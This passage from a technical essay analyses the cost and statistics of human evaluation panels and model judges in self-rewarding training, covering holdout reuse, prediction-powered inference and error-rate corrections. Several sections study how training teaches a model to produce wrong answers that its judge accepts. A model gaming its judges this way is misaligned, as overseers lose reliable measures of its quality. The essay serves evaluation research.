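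Prolific lets researchers reject submissions without paying if participants fail attention checks, but only under specific conditions. Researchers must make a small payment to people their study screens out. The main effort with experts is finding them. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, after an interview by an AI avatar.

Giving raters less time can save money, depending on the mistakes it causes. Bianet describes a contractor whose client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay when people exceeded it. If halving the time lowers agreement from 80% to 71%, and all disagreement comes from independent mistakes, the panel needs 1.4 times as many judgements at half the price each, so it costs about 30% less. But hurried raters also share mistakes, such as trusting a confident tone, and extra judgements do not remove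 those. Short time limits make more sense for comparing the tone of two emails than for checking two tax calculations.

### How many panels a budget buys

If a budget pays for *B* decisive judgements, the number of panels it buys is

panels = Bδ² / 2.63,

where δ is the margin that each panel must detect with 90% power. Halving the margin leaves a quarter as many panels. The table shows what $100,000 buys at $1.43 for a crowd judgement and about $150 for an expert's, before ties and quality control.

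| Win rate to detect | Judgements per panel | Crowd panels | Expert panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 411 | 170 | 1.6 |
| 54% | 1,642 | 43 | 0.4 |
| 52% | 6,568 | 11 | 0.1 |
| 51% | 26,300 | 2.7 | 0.03 |

A company that spends heavily on training can easily afford a monthly crowd panel large enough to detect two-point gains. Doing the same with experts who spend an hour on each judgement would cost about $12 million a year. For most expert work, developers will have to settle for detecting larger gains or run the panel only before important releases.

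### Turnaround

If 200 crowd workers share 550 hours of work, each does less than three hours, so a well-organised panel could finish in a few days. Experts have less time to give. Angelo reports that some of Mercor's contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. Fifty experts working 10 hours a week would need about four weeks to complete the 1,980 hours in GDPval's design, and about 13 weeks to complete 6,568 hours. Hiring more experts at short notice may not be possible, since Mercor's chief executive says demand is three to four times what the company can supply.

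A training iteration can be much faster than an expert panel. The last iteration of the original self-rewarding loop used fewer than 7,000 pairs of answers, which a modern cluster can probably generate, score and train on within a day. At that speed, the panel's results on one checkpoint would arrive about 28 iterations later. Large reinforcement learning runs last longer, but developers will still want to make decisions during them.

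Testing every iteration would also be wasteful. If developers wait several iterations between panels, they need fewer panels and the accumulated gains are easier to detect. The table assumes that each checkpoint beats its predecessor 51% of the time.

| Iterations between panels | Win rate to detect | Judgements per panel | Judgements over 20 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 26,300 | 525,000 |
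| 2 | 52% | 6,568 | 66,000 |
| 5 | 55% | 1,051 | 4,200 |
| 10 | 60% | 263 | 530 |

Doubling the interval halves the number of panels and quarters the size of each, so the total falls by a factor of eight. But faults take longer to discover. If a panel runs every ten iterations and its results take seven more to arrive, a fault can persist for 17 iterations before anyone learns of it. Developers can keep training while they wait if they save the old checkpoints, but they may have to throw the later work away. The saving also depends on steady progress, and widely spaced panels cannot show which iterations helped.

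### False successes and lucky checkpoints

Frequent testing causes a statistical problem even when panels are cheap. If a test has a 5% chance of declaring a gain that does not exist, the chance of at least one false success in 20 independent tests is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

With the two-sided tests used for the sample sizes above, half of the false alarms would appear as losses, and the chance of a false gain is 40%. Either figure is too high for a team that plans to release the first checkpoint that passes.

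Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score causes a similar error, even without a significance test. If ten checkpoints are all as good as the baseline and each receives 500 judgements, their measured win rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The largest of ten such values is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring checkpoint appears to win about 53.4% of the time purely by chance.

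If the checkpoints do differ, the one with the highest score is probably better than average, but usually by much less than it appears. Suppose their true win rates have a standard deviation of one point. The measured rates then have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and the top checkpoint is expected to score 3.8 points above the average. Only one sixth of the variance comes from real differences, so its expected true advantage is one sixth of 3.8, or about 0.6 points. Choosing it is still better than choosing at random, but reporting its measured win rate would overstate its true win rate by about 3.2 points on average.

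### Error budgets

The simplest correction is to decide in advance how much risk of a false result to accept over the whole project and divide it among the tests. For an overall risk of 5% across 20 tests, each test uses a threshold of 0.25%. This raises the number of judgements each panel needs by 76%, from 6,568 to about 11,600.

The shares do not have to be equal. Developers could reserve half of the 5% for the panel that decides on release, which would then need only 18% more judgements than an uncorrected one. The other 19 panels would share the remaining half and use stricter thresholds. This seems sensible, since a false success halfway through training is usually easier to correct than one at release. The split works only if developers count every test, including those they abandoned or ran on only some of the prompts.

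### Tests that allow stopping at any time

An error budget has to be planned in advance, but people like to check results as they come in. If an analyst runs an ordinary 5% test at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%, and if the checking never stops, a false alarm is certain.

A sequential test avoids this by using a rule that remains valid however often someone looks. One version works like a bet:

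1. A gambler starts with $1.
2. Before each verdict, the gambler stakes 4% of the current money on the checkpoint at even odds.
3. If the money reaches $20, the developers stop and declare a gain.

When the two models are equally good, the bets are fair, and fair bets have at most a one-in-20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The risk of a false success is therefore at most 5%, even if the developers check the results after every verdict.

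The money takes about 3,700 verdicts on average to reach $20 at a true win rate of 52%, and about 1,250 at 54%. A fixed panel that tests only for a gain, planned for 52% and 90% power, uses about 5,350 verdicts at either rate. But when there is no gain, the sequential test usually runs until the developers give up, and to match the fixed panel's 90% power they must be willing to collect up to about 7,500 verdicts. The stake also determines which gains the test can detect. At a true win rate of 51%, a gambler who stakes 4% makes no progress in the long run.

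The study of executive decisions shows how much expert time early stopping might save. When Arnal and colleagues drew random subsets of their 413 questions, 100 questions were typically enough to separate each model from the next at the 1% level. Each question took about ten hours of expert time, so the other 313 took more than 3,000 hours. However, they knew that 100 were enough only after collecting all 413, and a sequential test would have required somewhat more evidence. The full set also allowed them to compare results across fields such as finance and marketing, for which 100 questions would have been too few.

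Sequential methods can also give a range for the win rate that stays valid whenever developers stop collecting labels. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, built such ranges using model judges to reduce the number of human labels needed. On Chatbot Arena data, they needed about 870 human labels to narrow the range to ten points, compared with 1,100 for the best rival method. An ordinary 95% interval of that width, calculated once at a planned time, needs at most 385. Being able to stop at any time therefore requires many more labels when developers want a precise estimate rather than a quick decision. The method also assumes that the prompts and the human standards stay the same throughout, so it doesn't protect against rater drift.

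### A fresh confirmation sample

When developers choose a checkpoint for its high panel score, a second panel on new prompts can check the result. Collecting 500 judgements on each of ten checkpoints, then 6,568 on the winner, takes about 11,600 in total. Testing all ten well enough to detect a 52% win rate, with the allowed false-positive rate divided among the ten tests, would take more than 100,000.

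The cheaper design often sends the wrong checkpoint to the second panel. If one of the ten truly wins 52% of the time and the others 50%, the stronger one comes top in the first round only about 31% of the time. Otherwise, the second panel will correctly find no gain in a checkpoint that won by luck, and the stronger one will go unused. It may be better to choose the candidate with a model judge and tests with known answers, and to save the human judgements for checking it.

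The confirmation needs new prompts as well as new raters, because part of a lucky score comes from prompts that happened to suit the checkpoint. When raters agree 71% of the time and the verdicts split about evenly, about 42% of the variance comes from the prompts. A second panel with new raters but the same prompts and answers would still show about 1.4 of the 3.4 illusory points.

### When a reused panel stops being held out

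Choosing a checkpoint uses the panel once, but developers often use it repeatedly during training. After one wave, they might reduce the reward for long introductions because raters disliked them. After the next, they might add training on cover letters because the checkpoint lost on those. Each change may be sensible, and no verdict enters the training data, but the model gradually comes to suit those particular prompts and raters.

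In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the danger of reusing a holdout set, which is data kept back to test a model. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a randomly chosen label. No program could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy on new data. Their simulated analyst picked features that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the holdout set. The analyst had used the holdout set only to check which features to keep, but the small errors from those choices added up to a large overestimate of accuracy.

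Dwork and colleagues proposed a procedure called Thresholdout to make reuse safer. It compares the results on the training and holdout data. If they are close, the analyst sees only the training result. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst sees the holdout result with random noise added, and the procedure subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the procedure stops returning results. In the same experiment, it prevented the false 63% result.

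The proof holds for any source of the first estimate, so with a panel, the model judge's win rate could replace the training result. An independent analyst would run the panel. If the judge's win rate was within, say, four points of the panel's, the analyst would tell the training team only that. Otherwise, the team would receive the panel's win rate with noise added, and each such disclosure would use up part of the budget.

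*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes another way to restrict feedback, designed for machine learning competitions in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on hidden labels. A team can exploit these scores by submitting random guesses, keeping those that score better than chance and combining them by majority vote. The false gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 100 times as many submissions make it about ten times as large. Under the Ladder, a team sees a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise sees the previous best again. The error in the displayed score then grows at most roughly with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

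Under this rule, a panel would announce a win rate only when it beats the previous best by at least two points. Starting from 50%, it could make at most 25 announcements, which limits how much the training team can learn about the panel's peculiarities. If several training runs share the same prompts, each gets its own series of announcements, much like a separate account on a leaderboard. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the sample needed to keep the error within a given limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

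The guarantees are too weak to confirm late-stage gains, which may be only two points. For 6,568 verdicts and 20 checkpoints, the Ladder's error bound is about eight points before multiplying by an unknown constant. Dwork and colleagues likewise used looser settings in their experiment than their proof requires. But these are worst-case results, and ordinary use may do less harm. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition, they found little overfitting, and the Ladder's ranking was close to the original. They suggest that people who use a holdout set only to check for a clear improvement are already following something like the Ladder.

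Reuse also saves less for a panel than for a competition's holdout set. A competition can score any number of submissions against the same hidden labels for free, but people must judge each new checkpoint's answers, so reusing a panel's prompts saves only the cost of writing them. For everyday requests this cost is small, so developers should draw new prompts for every wave and keep only the control pairs, whose answers never change. For professional tasks that take hours to prepare, they could divide the collection into batches and retire each one after its results have influenced training.

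If the same kind of raters with the same instructions keep steering training, the model can learn what pleases or fools them in general, and that will work even on new prompts. Thresholdout and the Ladder do not prevent this, because they protect only against overfitting to a particular sample. The release decision is safer if it uses prompts and raters that played no part in earlier waves, preferably with a correctness check that the training team did not design.

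### Fixed schedules and warning signs

Developers can run panels on a fixed schedule or wait for a warning sign. A schedule makes it easier to book raters, plan an error budget and compare waves. It also covers ordinary periods, and developers need those results to learn how much the judge and the panel usually differ. But developers then pay for panels even when little has changed, and a fault that appears just after one wave can go unnoticed until the next. A team that knows the dates may also postpone a risky change until the panel is over. Choosing some dates at random would make this harder.

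Running a panel only when warning signs appear means spending money when trouble is more likely. Suitable signs include a jump in the model judge's scores while scores on tests with known answers stay flat, a sudden increase in answer length, or complaints from testers. A small panel is enough for a first look. Detecting an eight-point gap between the judge and the panel takes about 480 pairs, which cost roughly $700 in crowd judgements.

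Alarms miss some faults. The persuasive wrong answers in Zhou's audit would not have set off an alarm for length, and perhaps not one for disagreement between judges. An answer key reveals such faults, but advice and explanations have no answer key.

Triggered panels also overstate the typical gap between the judge's scores and human ratings during training, because developers run them when the judge's score is unusually high, which is often partly luck. A reasonable arrangement is a full panel every few months and before each major release, with some money set aside for small panels in between. For expert work, developers also need reviewers lined up in advance, because a triggered panel is of little use if finding a cardiologist takes two months.

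## Combining a few human judgements with many model judgements

A model judge can compare thousands more pairs than a human panel at little extra cost, but high agreement with people is not enough to justify replacing the panel. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that a judge agreeing with people on 95% of items can still put a model's score five points too high or too low, because its mistakes may all go in the same direction. If developers knew only the judge's agreement rate, it would have to be above 99% for them to reliably rank models two points apart. They can do better by having people judge a small random sample, measuring the judge's error on it, and using that to correct the judge's result on everything else.

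### Prediction-powered inference

The standard method for this is *prediction-powered inference*. A model judge compares the checkpoint with its baseline on a large set of prompts. On a smaller set, drawn at random from the same source, both the judge and the human panel compare them. If a verdict counts as 1 for the checkpoint and 0 for the baseline, then

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the small set.

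In the earlier example of 500 pairs, the panel preferred the checkpoint in 54% of pairs and the judge preferred it in 62%. Suppose the judge alone then compares another 20,000 pairs and prefers the checkpoint in 63% of them. The estimate is 63% + (54% − 62%) = 55%.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. The judge's average is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels in expectation and leaves only the human average. With a judge that always prefers the checkpoint, the estimate is 100% + (54% − 100%) = 54%, the same as the panel's result. The cancellation requires the small set that people judge to be a random sample. If people judge only short answers, they measure the judge's error on short answers, which may differ from its error on long ones.

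A poor judge can still add noise. In the example, the judge and the panel disagree on 30% of the pairs, and the estimate has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The panel's own win rate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the developers would have done better to ignore the judge. The remedy is to give the judge a weight λ:

estimate = panel's average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the small set).

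A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 leaves the panel's result unchanged. The bracketed term measures whether the small set happened to be more or less favourable to the checkpoint than usual. Here it was slightly less favourable, since the judge's figure was 62% on the small set and 63% elsewhere. The best weight is the covariance of the human and model verdicts divided by the variance of the model verdicts, about 0.4 here. The estimate is then 54.4%, with a standard error of 2.1 points.

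### How far model judgements stretch a panel

The saving depends on the correlation *r* between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. With the best weight and unlimited model judgements, the variance is 1 − r² times that of the panel alone, so each human judgement is worth

1 / (1 − r²)

ordinary ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that when verdicts are two-way, no other unbiased method that uses only these verdicts can do better. The table applies the formula to a panel that has to detect a 52% win rate with 90% power. It assumes that the human and model verdicts both split about evenly, in which case *r* is twice the agreement rate minus 1.

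| Judge agrees with a rater on | Correlation | One human judgement is worth | Human judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | 1 | 6,568 |
| 60% of pairs | 0.2 | 1.04 | 6,300 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.33 | 4,900 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.56 | 4,200 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 1.96 | 3,350 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.78 | 2,360 |

Developers can get most of this benefit with a moderate number of model judgements. At a correlation of 0.5, ten model judgements for every human one make each human judgement worth 1.29 used alone, and the limit is 1.33 however many model judgements are added.

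Actual model judges are often near the top of the table, where the gain is small. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with Chatbot Arena voters in about 62% of comparisons. If those comparisons had no ties and split evenly, each human judgement combined with the model's judgements would be worth only 1.06 human judgements used alone. The GPT-5 grader for GDPval agreed with experts 66% of the time, which makes each expert judgement worth roughly 1.11. On a panel of 6,568 expert judgements, this gain saves about 670 hours, or $100,000. On a crowd panel of the same size, it saves less than $1,000.

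Disagreement among raters limits how many human judgements even an ideal judge can replace. If two raters would give different verdicts on a pair, the result depends on which of them sees it, and the judge cannot predict that. The square of *r* therefore cannot exceed the correlation between two raters' verdicts on the same pair. When raters agree 71% of the time, that correlation is 0.42, and adding model judgements can make each human judgement count for at most about 1.7 human judgements. In the study of short stories, the correlation between readers was only 0.03, which lowers the limit to 1.03, so model judgements add almost nothing to a panel on questions of taste that divide readers this much.

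### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem concerns judges that are no better than the model they judge. Let *b* be the share of answers that the evaluated model gets right, and *A* the share that the judge marks correctly. The theorem states that

if 0.5 ≤ A ≤ b, then r² ≤ 0.5.

The judge can then cut the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many answers it marks. The theorem assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and the judge marks it as one or the other, that people label a random sample, and that the final estimate must be unbiased. It also treats the judge as a black box, so it does not cover methods that learn to predict from a prompt's text where the judge tends to fail.

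The proof holds the accuracies of the model and the judge fixed and finds which pattern of judge errors makes the judge's marks most informative. Suppose that the model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge marks 90 of the 100 answers correctly. A judge that accepted every answer would reach this accuracy, but its marks would give no information because they would never vary. In the best case, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and also rejects ten right ones by mistake. Every answer it accepts is then right, and half of the 20 it rejects are wrong. The variance falls from 0.09 to 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, so each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. As both accuracies approach 100%, this figure approaches 2 without reaching it. If the judge instead accepts every wrong answer, the figure is at most 1.125.

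A better judge raises the limit in proportion. The limit is four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, and 20 if it makes a tenth as many. The theorem therefore gives little reason to avoid using the best available model to judge a small one, but it is much more discouraging for a developer whose new model may be the best available.

The savings that Dorner and colleagues measured were mostly smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, they marked other models against answers from leading models of 2024. The savings factor was often well below two, and exceeded two only for Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model than the judges. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts brought the factor close to two for some of the six models, but never above it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no marks helped somewhat and raised the factor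 slightly above two for a model about five points less accurate than the judge. Those judges are now old, but better ones do not change the limit if the models they judge have improved as much.

The theorem suits right-or-wrong marking better than a close contest between two models. In a contest, *b* is the checkpoint's win rate, so at 52% the theorem applies only to a judge that agrees with people at most 52% of the time. Any decent judge agrees more often than that, so the theorem doesn't limit how much it can help, but its correlation with human judgements still does. For one human judgement to be worth more than two without the judge, the judge would have to agree with individual raters on over 85% of pairs, which is impossible if the raters agree with one another on only 71%.

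### When a model judges itself

A model that marks answers as accurately as it writes them meets the condition with *A* = *b*. If training improves both skills equally, the limit stays at two at every checkpoint, so the model never judges well enough to replace the panel. People who expect more from self-judgement usually argue that judging is easier than answering, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. Where that is true, *A* exceeds *b* and larger savings are possible.

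A model's mistakes as a judge tend to match its mistakes as a writer. If a model marks its own answers by comparing them with what it would answer, and its answer never changes, it accepts them all. Dorner and colleagues analyse a related case for yes-or-no questions, in which the new model is right wherever the judge is right and on some further questions as well. The judge then accepts all the new model's remaining mistakes and rejects exactly the answers that have improved. Combined with the judge's scores, each human label is worth at most 1.125 human labels used alone. Without human correction, the judge's scores rank such improved models in reverse order. An improved checkpoint judged by its predecessor may be close to this case.

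Zhou's audit, which used an answer key in place of people, shows how little self-judgement can add. Before training, the correlation between the model's verdicts and the truth was about 0.28, so adding unlimited self-judgements to 1,000 labels would have been equivalent to having about 1,090 labels. Training reduced the correlation to about 0.09 and the equivalent number of labels to about 1,010.

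Zhou's remedy is to have the judge solve the problem itself. When the judge did this without seeing the model's answer, its verdicts were accurate enough that one label combined with them was worth more than ten labels alone. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the model being judged, with its reasoning switched off, answered about 20% correctly, so the judge was better than the model, as the theorem requires.

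### Correction by the judge's error rates

Another way to correct a judge is to measure how often it makes each kind of mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that dates from 1978 and also serves to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula is the earlier equation for a judge's pass rate, solved for the true accuracy *a*. With *f* again for the false positive rate and *m* for the share of right answers that the judge rejects, it is

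a = (pass rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers, rejects 10% of right ones and passes 60% of all answers, the true accuracy is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%.

With the error-rate formula, the labelled answers can come from an easier or harder set than the ones under test. Suppose people label a set on which the model is right 75% of the time. This judge's two kinds of mistake cancel on that set, so prediction-powered inference would make no correction and would report 60% on the test set, where the true figure is 50%. The error-rate formula would still give 50%. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the formula stays unbiased when only the mix of right and wrong answers changes.

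The formula adds noise to the estimate. If the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, it must mark over 85% of each correctly before the formula can beat averaging the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which is easier for judges, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

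The formula also assumes that *f* and *m* are the same in the labelled set and the test set. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge and instructions for both. In self-rewarding training, a shared judge and instructions are not enough, because the model learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts.

Zhou's figures show what happens when developers use rates from before training. At that point the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and 96.4% of right ones, so the divisor in the formula is 0.313. In one of the training runs, the judge afterwards accepted 92% of all answers. The formula then gives

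(0.918 − 0.651) / 0.313 ≈ 85%.

| Estimate of accuracy after training | Result |
|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 92% |
| Corrected by the average human–judge difference from before training | 41% |
| Corrected by the error rates from before training | 85% |
| Answer key | 20% |

Both corrections fail, but the error-rate formula fails worse and can show a larger improvement than the uncorrected scores. The pass rate rose by about 20 points, from 72% to 92%. Dividing by 0.313 more than triples that gain, so the corrected accuracy appears to rise by 64 points, from 21% to 85%, when the true accuracy did not rise at all. A developer who saw a chart marked "corrected" would be more likely to believe the gain and not ask for new labels.

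Keeping an old copy of the judge does not solve the problem. Zhou froze the original judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after training. Its false positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion-parameter version. The answers had changed, so the judge's old error rates no longer applied.

A much smaller change would be enough to mislead a late-stage panel. If *f* rises by Δf and *m* stays the same, the formula overstates accuracy by

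(1 − a)Δf / (1 − m − f),

where *f* is the old rate. With an accuracy of 50%, a rise in *f* from 10% to 13%, and *m* at 10%, the error is almost two points. Ruling out such a rise with 90% power would take about 2,400 wrong answers from each checkpoint, so developers can't cheaply verify that the old rates still hold.

Human labels must come from the current checkpoint's answers. With fresh labels, the error-rate formula and weighted prediction-powered inference are both sound in principle, but the formula can be extremely noisy. After Zhou's training, the judge accepted 91% of wrong answers and 96% of right ones, which shrank the formula's divisor to 0.06. With 500 fresh labels, the formula's standard error would be roughly 20 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for counting the right answers among the same 500. Weighted prediction-powered inference is safer because at worst it should be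 about as precise as the panel alone. Developers can even choose its weight, λ, from old labels. If the judge's behaviour has changed since then, a poor weight adds noise, but the fresh human labels still keep the estimate unbiased.

This makes the method less economical for self-improvement than for a benchmark that scores one finished model. Developers need a new sample of human labels each time they want a trustworthy figure, rather than paying once for 1,000 labels and using them to correct the judge at every later checkpoint.

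### Choosing which answers people check

People need not check every answer with the same probability. In the procedure that Gao and colleagues call adaptive auditing, a program sees the judges' verdicts on each item and decides at random, with a known probability π, whether to ask a person. For each item it then computes

prediction + (1/π) × (human verdict − prediction) if a person checked it, or just the prediction if not,

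and averages the results. An item with a one-in-ten chance of a check counts ten times when it gets one, which makes up for the similar items that nobody checked. As in prediction-powered inference, the average is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. The guarantee that developers may stop at any time rests on the same kind of betting argument as the sequential test described earlier.

The best probability of sending an item to a human is proportional to how uncertain the human verdict is, given the judges' scores. The program learns this uncertainty from the items humans have already checked. In a simulation with three judges, the full procedure needed 620 human labels to narrow the range for the average verdict to ten points, while prediction-powered inference with a random sample needed 880. Most of that reduction came from using the judges' scores better. When Gao and colleagues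 changed only how items were chosen, the learned rule needed about 10% fewer labels to reach a target range narrower than ten points.

Two obvious rules for choosing which items people check did not help. Checking items on which the model judges were undecided worked about as well as choosing at random, and checking items on which the judges disagreed was markedly worse. Such disagreement probably reflects differences between the judges more than division among people. Sending only the disputed items to the panel, without the random selection and reweighting, would also bias the result.

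Choosing adaptively which prompts people check helps less with win rates than with questions that have clear answers. People's verdicts on an obviously correct answer hardly vary, so checking it again adds little. On a preference question, the standard deviation of a single verdict is 0.50 if readers split evenly and still 0.46 if they split 70 to 30, so such prompts should have nearly the same chance of being checked. Gao and colleagues achieved their saving on Chatbot Arena when measuring how often a model judge matched the voters, not when measuring a model's win rate.

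A new checkpoint produces different answers, so the developers have to start a new estimate. They can keep the rule for choosing items, because an outdated rule wastes some checks but doesn't bias the result. Any mistake the raters share carries over into the estimate.

### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

When human labels are very scarce, developers may accept a little bias in return for less noise. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that best explain all the human and model labels. They restrict each error rate to a limited range so that a few odd labels can't push it to an implausible value.

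They calculate the ranges from the human labels, as intervals with a 75% probability of containing the true rate. The ranges narrow as labels are added. If a range misses the true rate, the estimate is biased. In their tests, the mean squared error, which counts both bias and noise, was up to 9% lower than with comparable methods. Estimating one error rate for answers on which the judge was more confident and another for those on which it was less confident reduced the error by up to 30%. Reductions of 9% and 30% are equivalent to having about 10% and 40% more human labels. The reductions were largest when there were few labels.

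The limits have to describe the judge's behaviour on the current checkpoint. Suppose developers decided from experience before training that the judge never accepts more than 70% of wrong answers. If it then passed 92% of a very large set of answers, the method would put the model's accuracy at about 73% or more, because at any lower accuracy fewer answers would pass even if the judge accepted every right one. Fresh human labels showing an accuracy of 20% could not correct this estimate, because the model labels would far outnumber them. Shen and colleagues avoid this error by deriving the limits from labels on the same model's answers, but developers who reuse limits from an earlier checkpoint risk it.

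### Whether several judges can replace people

Averaging the verdicts of many model judges does not remove the mistakes they share, so a developer can't rely on it to avoid human labels altogether. Zhou's audit suggests that there are many shared mistakes. On wrong answers, the verdicts of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges had pairwise correlations of 0.29 to 0.38. By the same formula as for repeated human ratings, any number of judges with a correlation of 0.33 would be no more informative than three independent ones.

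Training had created much of the overlap. After training, all three judges accepted 255 wrong answers to questions where they had not all accepted the earlier answer. For 117 of these, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer. The problem also appears without training. On programming problems, three judges all accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times as many as they would have if their mistakes were independent. Changing the voting rule cannot fix this, because every sensible rule accepts an answer that all the judges accept.

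Agreement among judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right. After Zhou's training, the Qwen and Gemma judges gave the same verdict on more than 80% of the wrong answers, although each agreed with the answer key on less than 10% of them. The same could happen with preferences. Two judges that favoured the reasoning model as heavily as the judge in the short-story study did would agree with each other at least 96% of the time, but with a typical reader only about 55%.

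Statistical adjustments for known biases do not remove the need for people either. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examine the usual model, in which the log-odds that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 are

(q₁ − q₂) + c(x₁ − x₂),

where *q* is an answer's quality, *x* measures how elaborate it is, and *c* is the judge's taste for elaboration. Add any number δ times *x* to each answer's quality and subtract δ from *c*, and every predicted verdict stays the same. The judge's comparisons therefore fit equally well whether the judge is biased towards elaborate answers or elaborate answers are better. On 48 sets of real comparisons, every value of *c* fitted exactly as well as every other, and 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. More judges would not help, since δ can be the same for all of them.

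An adjustment can still work if elaboration has little to do with quality. The adjustment improved rankings on LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs good answers with superficially attractive bad ones, but made them worse on two ordinary collections. Xu and colleagues propose checking the adjustment against a few trusted labels. With ten or more labels, their check let through no harmful adjustments in 6,000 trials, though they claim only that the true rate of such errors is below about 6%. Alternatively, developers can show the judge plain and elaborate versions of the same content, so that any consistent preference must be about presentation. This method works only for features that someone has thought to vary, so it would not find a persuasive error that nobody has noticed.

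Using better judges reduces some of these biases. GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate of two answers with equal content, but the strongest of the 15 judges that Xu and colleagues tested had no such preference. However, this preference is a well-known fault, and the shared mistakes that matter most in self-rewarding training are those newly found during training.

Several judges are more useful as additional predictors in prediction-powered inference, where human labels determine how much weight each one gets. Suppose each judge's verdicts correlate at 0.4 with a human rater's. Using one judge makes each human judgement worth 1.19 human judgements used alone. If the judges correlate at 0.7 with one another, three of them raise that to 1.25, and an unlimited number raise it to only 1.30. Two judges that correlate at 0.2 with each other raise it to 1.36, so adding one judge that makes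 different mistakes helps more than adding any number of similar ones.
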